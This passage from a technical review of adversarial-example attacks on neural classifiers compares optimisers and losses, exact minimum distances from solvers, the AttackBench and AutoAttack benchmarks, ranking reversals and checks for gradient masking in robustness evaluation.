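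On the other ConvNeXt network, the top three attacks all used the DLR loss, and the optimiser made a large difference. The median perturbation was 0.0124 with AdaMax, 0.0135 with Adam and 0.0157 with gradient descent, 26% more than with AdaMax. Carlini and Wagner's finding that different optimisers give solutions of identical quality doesn't hold here, even after tuning.

For three CIFAR-10 networks, the published results also make it possible to separate the loss from the optimiser's settings. All the attacks in this table use gradient descent with a cosine schedule, and the figures are accuracies at 8/255:

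| Network | Original FMN, logit margin | Tuned FMN, logit margin | Tuned FMN, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-106-16 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.2% | 64.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.5% | 60.9% | 59.6% |

Keeping the loss and improving the optimiser lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.1 points. Changing the loss as well lowered it by a further 0.3 to 1.3 points, though 0.3 points is only three of the 1,000 test images. The improvement to the optimiser includes more than tuning, because the new version of FMN takes the sign of the gradient instead of scaling it to unit L2 length. The comparison also somewhat understates the effect of the loss, because it is only possible on networks where the logit margin made the top three, which are the ones where it came close to DLR.

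Mura and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with two losses on the same 12 networks, without random starts. DLR was stronger than cross-entropy on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, by up to 3.5 points. Cross-entropy was stronger on all three ImageNet networks, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

The choice of loss made no visible difference to the median distance on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images. Tuned FMN reached a median of 0.053 with either cross-entropy or DLR, and Auto-PGD with bisection over the budget reached 0.054 with either loss.

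### Starting points and constraints

The starting point can have a large effect, though neither study isolates it. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a hundred runs of FAB lowered accuracy about 35 points more than a single run did. In Croce and Hein's L-infinity tests on what appears to be the same network, accuracy stayed between about 89% and 92% for every combination of loss, step size and momentum. The comparison is rough because the distance measures differ and a hundred runs take a hundred times as much computation. But an evaluator who compares losses from a single starting point could miss a much larger source of error.

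Constraint handling can matter about as much as the loss. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses, the logit margin with projection gave an average L2 distance of 3.41 for random targets. Replacing the logit margin with cross-entropy raised the distance to 4.11, and so did replacing projection with clipping inside the objective. This comparison may overstate the effect of the loss, since the log-probability loss, which should behave exactly like cross-entropy, reached 3.47 with projection.

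### Losses that suit one optimiser and not another

A loss that fails with one optimiser may work well with another. Carlini and Wagner's probability margin often failed in a penalty attack because its initial gradient was tiny and the distance term overwhelmed it. A fixed-budget attack has no distance term and usually takes steps of a set length, so a small gradient does little harm unless it rounds to zero.

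*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a probability margin loss for fixed-budget attacks. The rationale is that the softmax denominator contains every logit, so the gradient can follow directions that are absent from the logit margin's gradient. In a penalty attack, this dependence on the other classes can lengthen the perturbation, as the three-class example showed for cross-entropy. In a fixed-budget attack, the extra length does not matter as long as the perturbation stays within the budget.

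Two studies from 2025 vary parts of the attack separately, but on networks that predict quantities instead of classes. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) removes momentum and cosine annealing from an attack on a forecasting model, and separately replaces the attack's approximation of the model's inference process with a cruder one. The cruder approximation weakened the attack more. For temperature and wind speed, the attack kept most of its strength without momentum and annealing. This compares the optimiser with the function it differentiates, which is close to comparing it with the loss but not the same.

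*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) compares several losses, and also compares several update rules using the same loss. The networks it attacks approximate solutions to physical equations, so logit margins don't apply.

### Is there a controlled comparison for speech?

Recent attacks on audio models tend to keep the optimiser fixed. Schwarzer and colleagues used Adam for all their attacks on speech denoisers, starting with a learning rate of 0.01 and reducing it by 1% whenever the loss failed to improve for ten iterations in a row. Their comparison of a strict masking limit with a weighted penalty is therefore evidence about constraint handling, not the update rule.

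*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine three kinds of input, also uses projected gradient descent with Adam throughout. It starts the attack from either random noise or the soundtrack of a natural video. Starting from the soundtrack produced perturbations that sounded more natural on their own, which is a separate advantage from making the attack stronger.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* removes individual terms from the loss. Without the term that rewards transcription errors, the word error rate was 6.6%, close to the rate on clean audio. This result confirms that the attack needs the term, but it doesn't compare different ways of rewarding errors.

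None of these experiments helps explain the 7 dB improvement that Carlini and Wagner reported for speech. Even a fair test of the CTC loss against the margin loss would have to be repeated with at least two update rules to show whether the loss matters more than the optimiser. Each combination would also need several step sizes, since a learning rate chosen for one loss could disadvantage the other.

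## How close do these attacks come to the true minimum?

On networks small enough for an exact solver, Carlini and Wagner's attack came within about 12% of the true minimum distance on average, though some of its perturbations were far larger than necessary. For larger networks nobody knows the true minimum, so evaluators compare each attack with the best result that any attack has found. That comparison can't show when all the attacks miss a smaller perturbation, which can happen when a defence hides the gradients they follow.

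### Exact minima on small networks

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) checked the attack with Reluplex, the exact solver for ReLU networks. Their MNIST classifier had fewer than 100 hidden units, with 24 in each layer, and was 97% accurate. They trained a second version on attacked images, using Mądry and colleagues' method.

They attacked ten images, with each of the nine wrong labels as a target. Starting from each result, Reluplex then searched for closer adversarial examples until it either timed out or had determined the minimum distance to within 0.001. Reluplex handled only the L-infinity distance, so for L1 they rewrote each absolute value |z| as max(0, 2z) − z. This adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which slows the proofs.

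| Network and measure | Cases solved | Attack's average distance | Exact average distance | Average improvement per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained on attacked images, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained on attacked images, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

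Six cases are too few to support the 34.9%, as Carlini, Katz and their colleagues acknowledge. The 11.6% in the first row may not hold for images that are harder to attack, because Reluplex mostly finished the cases in which the adversarial example was close to the original image. The attack's average distance was 0.042 in the 38 solved cases and about 0.078 in the other 52.

Some individual errors were also much larger than the averages. In many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For one image of a 9, on the network trained on attacked images, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label. This happened because gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled at a local minimum. The attack found the exact solution when given a small initial step towards it, but an evaluator who doesn't already know the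 solution can only try random initial steps, which did not help much.

The attack was much more accurate for comparing the two networks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved on both, training on attacked images raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both networks' robustness by similar proportions, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. In seven of the 35 cases, the training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

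### What projected gradient descent missed

Tjeng and colleagues compared projected gradient descent with mixed-integer programming. Because they used fixed budgets, their results show how many vulnerable images an attack misses, not how much too long its perturbations are. Four of their MNIST networks share an architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, and each was trained for provable robustness at a different L-infinity radius. The solver settled every test image on all four:

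| Radius | Error on unaltered images | Error under projected gradient descent | Exact error under attack | Share of vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the others and excludes images that the network misclassifies without an attack. At a radius of 0.1, the attack underestimates the error rate by only 0.27 percentage points, but it misses about one in nine of the images on which it could have fooled the network. At a radius of 0.4, it misses more than two in five.

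Projected gradient descent starts at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image and succeeds only if the gradients lead from there to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is barely within that distance, few starting points are likely to lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact minimum distance and ran the attack from one random start per image. The attack nearly always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the permitted distance. More restarts would presumably have found some of the missed examples.

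Lower bounds certified without an exhaustive search can be much further from the true minimum than the distances attacks find. On small MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, the best such bound was less than half the exact L-infinity minimum. If an attack's distance and a certified bound of this kind are far apart, the true minimum may well be closer to the attack's distance.

### Measuring attacks against each other

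For larger networks, *AttackBench* replaces the unknown minimum with the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The paper reports a total of 815 configurations, but the itemised counts add up to 650.

Every implementation gets at most 2,000 queries per image, which allows about 1,000 steps for an attack with one forward and one backward pass per step. The benchmark counts the queries itself, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the best adversarial example from any step. If an attack is designed for a fixed perturbation budget, the search over budgets must fit within the same limit. The default settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack would use far more queries, so the benchmark shortens both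 the attack's runs and its search for c.

The optimality score compares areas under robustness-perturbation curves:

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the distance at which the best-known curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-known curve. An attack that matches the best-known distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. (The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0). That would be zero by definition, and weaker attacks would then get higher scores. Scionis and colleagues print the formula correctly.)

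The area under a curve is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Suppose the best known distances for the five images from the first section are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. Then A* is 0.46, and ρ(0) · ε₀ is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. An attack that finds distances of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1 has an area of 0.50, so its score is (0.88 − 0.50)/(0.88 − 0.46) = 0.38/0.42, or about 90%.

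If the hardest image had a distance of 5 instead of 1.1, and the attack again found it exactly, the attack's score would rise to almost 99% with its errors on the other images unchanged. A single very robust image can therefore push all the scores towards 100%, so a score of 99% doesn't mean that the perturbations are within 1% of the best known.

### The leading attacks

*AttackBench* averages each attack's score over the networks for a dataset. The two highest scores under each distance measure were:

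| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | sigma-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | sigma-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| L1 | primal-dual 93.2%, Auto-PGD 90.9% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, primal-dual 97.3% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% |
| L-infinity | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, primal-dual and FMN 98.2% |

Auto-PGD does well even though it was designed for fixed budgets. Scores are higher on ImageNet, perhaps partly because the benchmark ran only 35 implementations there, compared with 102 on CIFAR-10. The best-known distances are easier to match when they come from fewer implementations.

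No attack scored 100% on average, so even the leading attacks missed shorter perturbations that others had found. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the length of each step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Few of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum. The attacks differ in many ways at once, so these patterns don't show how much any one feature contributes.

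### One attack, several versions

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do. In L1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with the original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. Under a query limit, the extra starts use up the queries before the search can reach smaller perturbation budgets. The toolbox's default is a poor choice for this test, not a programming error, and it might be sensible without the limit.

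Another gap is harder to explain. On ImageNet, the version of Auto-PGD in a library called AdvLib scored 95.9% in L2 and 97.0% in L-infinity, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. *AttackBench* notes that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. But the two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10, and in the tests by Mura and colleagues, cross-entropy was slightly stronger than DLR on all three ImageNet networks. The loss alone is therefore unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 60 points. AdvLib is also the only library tested that lets a fixed-budget attack use a different budget for each image in a batch, which may have helped it search for the smallest one. (The benchmark's own table of leading attacks lists the two versions as similar in L2 on ImageNet, which contradicts the reported gap.)

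Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack waste queries by computing the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, when a single pass on the difference between the logits would give the same result.

Other versions simply crash. The original code for Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack stops if any image in the batch still has its correct label after initialisation. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can fail on a class index, and the L0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library can fail during its projection step. (The paper announces five such errors but describes three.)

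Such failures can make a good attack look weak. In L1 on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version of the boundary attack succeeded on only 38% of images and had an optimality score of 38%. If its successful perturbations had usually been long, the score should have been well below the success rate. The low score therefore probably reflects how often the attack returned nothing, and is little evidence of the quality of the perturbations it did find.

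Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that European rules now require high-risk AI systems to be robust, but a system that passes a certification test with a faulty attack may still be easy to fool. They advise evaluators to audit an attack's implementation before relying on it.

### AutoAttack and a set of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack is the usual standard for comparing defences, and the leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under it. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD, FAB, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients. The four attacks run in sequence, so an image that resists all of them takes the most queries. On the networks that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, the average number of queries per image ranged from about 190, where no image resisted all four attacks, to about 7,000, where 71% did.

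Scionis and colleagues looked for a combination of minimum-norm attacks that could do better. They used 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, nearly all trained to be robust. They chose the combination on 17 of these and tested it on the other 13. They had seven attacks to choose from. They also ran each attack against the nine most likely wrong classes, and ran the five that support random restarts from five extra starting points. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries.

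A greedy procedure divided the queries by repeatedly giving more to whichever run would raise average optimality most per added query, until it had used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 in total. Some attacks got only 100 or 200 queries because they stopped improving early. The two larger sets extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue later.

The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out networks the combination matched or beat AutoAttack:

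| Measure | Optimality, 4,000 queries | Optimality, 12,000 queries | Accuracy at the standard budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The improvement is clearest in L2. At the standard budget, the 12,000-query combination reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network it left 15.5% accuracy and AutoAttack left 20.3%, so AutoAttack had overstated that network's robustness by at least 4.8 points. At the standard L-infinity budget, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. It also used fewer queries, never more than about 6,700 per image on the held-out networks.

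The optimality comparison is biased towards the new combination for two reasons. First, the combination's attacks come from the same pool that defines the best-known distances, so its score measures how much of the whole pool's success a small subset can reproduce. Second, AutoAttack's curve is linearly interpolated between ten budgets, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve falls below the interpolated one. The accuracy comparison at the standard budget has neither problem, and it provides strong evidence of an improvement in L2, moderate evidence in L1 and none in L-infinity.

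### Why rankings can reverse

Accuracy at one budget doesn't measure how far beyond that budget each image's minimum distance lies. Suppose nine of ten images have a minimum distance of 0.6 on network A, which misclassifies the tenth without any attack. On network B, six images have a minimum distance of 1 and four have a minimum distance of 0.3. At a budget of 0.5, A is 90% accurate and B is 60% accurate. At 0.8, A's accuracy falls to 0% and B's stays at 60%.

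Scionis and colleagues found a similar pair of networks on CIFAR-10. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against L-infinity attacks was 70.3% accurate, and one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together was 58.9% accurate. The second network was more accurate at larger budgets, and the area under its whole curve of accuracy against budget was slightly larger.

Such reversals beyond the standard budget are more common under some measures than others. In L-infinity, only one was observed, between two ImageNet networks. Rankings also changed below the standard budget, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places over the full range of L-infinity budgets.

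An alternative is to rank networks by the area under each network's curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical network that has, for each image, the largest distance found on any network. This avoids choosing a budget, but it averages over budgets that may not matter equally to the user. It still requires choosing a distance measure, and that choice can change the ranking. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in L-infinity was in the bottom half in L0, L1 and L2.

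A ranking of networks by robustness can also be wrong because the attack comes closer to the minimum on some networks than on others. AutoAttack's L2 optimality on the held-out networks ranged from 93.7% to almost 100%, so it overestimated some networks' robustness much more than others'.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. They reject the new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established one's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new curve. This shows that the new defence would do worse if both were attacked with 12,000 queries, but not that it is less robust, since a stronger attack could lower the established defence's curve as well.

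### When the best-known distance is far from the minimum

An optimality score depends on which attacks are in the pool. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, DDN beat Carlini and Wagner's attack, so DDN would probably have scored close to 100% in a pool of only those two. But its median L2 distance on that network was about 65% larger than that of Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack.

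Adding attacks helps only if they fail on different images. The pool used by Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient-based attacks, and the Reluplex experiments showed that when gradient descent goes in the wrong direction for one target label, it often does so for others. If every attack in a pool fails in the same way, the best-known distances are too long, but the scores still look excellent. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fairly evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

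### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides adversarial examples from attacks without removing them. Defensive distillation did this by enlarging the logits. Other defences add a processing step with no useful gradient, or randomness that changes the gradient at every query.

Rounding the input is a simple example. The linear classifier from the first section has an L-infinity distance of 5/7, or about 0.71, at the point (2, 1). Suppose it rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. Tiny input changes then usually leave the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack never leaves its starting point. The true distance has hardly changed, because lowering both coordinates by slightly more than 0.75 rounds them to 1.2 and 0.2, where the score is −0.6.

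The attack returns no adversarial example here, so a robustness-perturbation curve would count the point as robust at every distance, and an average over successful attacks would leave it out. In both cases the defence looks better than it is. According to Carlini and colleagues, new attacks had already broken seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 (a major machine-learning conference), more than half of those proposed there. Tjeng and colleagues cite the same attacks as an example of overcoming obfuscated gradients, another name for masking.

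Several checks can reveal the problem:

- **Remove the distance limit.** An attack that may change the image completely should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means that it is failing.
- **Compare one step with many.** Projected gradient descent should do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method at the same budget. If it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading.
- **Attack without gradients.** A random search, or adversarial examples made on another network, should not succeed where a well-run gradient attack fails. This is one reason to include Square in AutoAttack.
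- **Change the scale of the logits.** Dividing every logit by the same number leaves the decision boundary in place. If this makes an attack much stronger, as it did for projected gradient descent in Croce and Hein's test, the attack was failing before.

Once a check has failed, the evaluator can adapt the attack to the defence. In the rounding example, the attack can keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient. It then recovers the original gradient, (3, 4), and can find the adversarial points just beyond 0.75.

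Attack results can also be misleading without any masking. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that someone could train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below the test budget, where projected gradient descent often misses them. Testing at several budgets should expose this, because a slightly larger budget would make the same examples easier to find.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues propose applying the defence to a network small enough for an exact solver and measuring whether the true minimum distance increases. Masked gradients can't affect the result, because the solver doesn't follow gradients. They argue that a defence that doesn't work on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one, so the small test should expose it. A good result, such as the 4.2-fold increase they found for training on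 attacked images, is weaker evidence about large networks, because the proof covers only the small network and the images tested.
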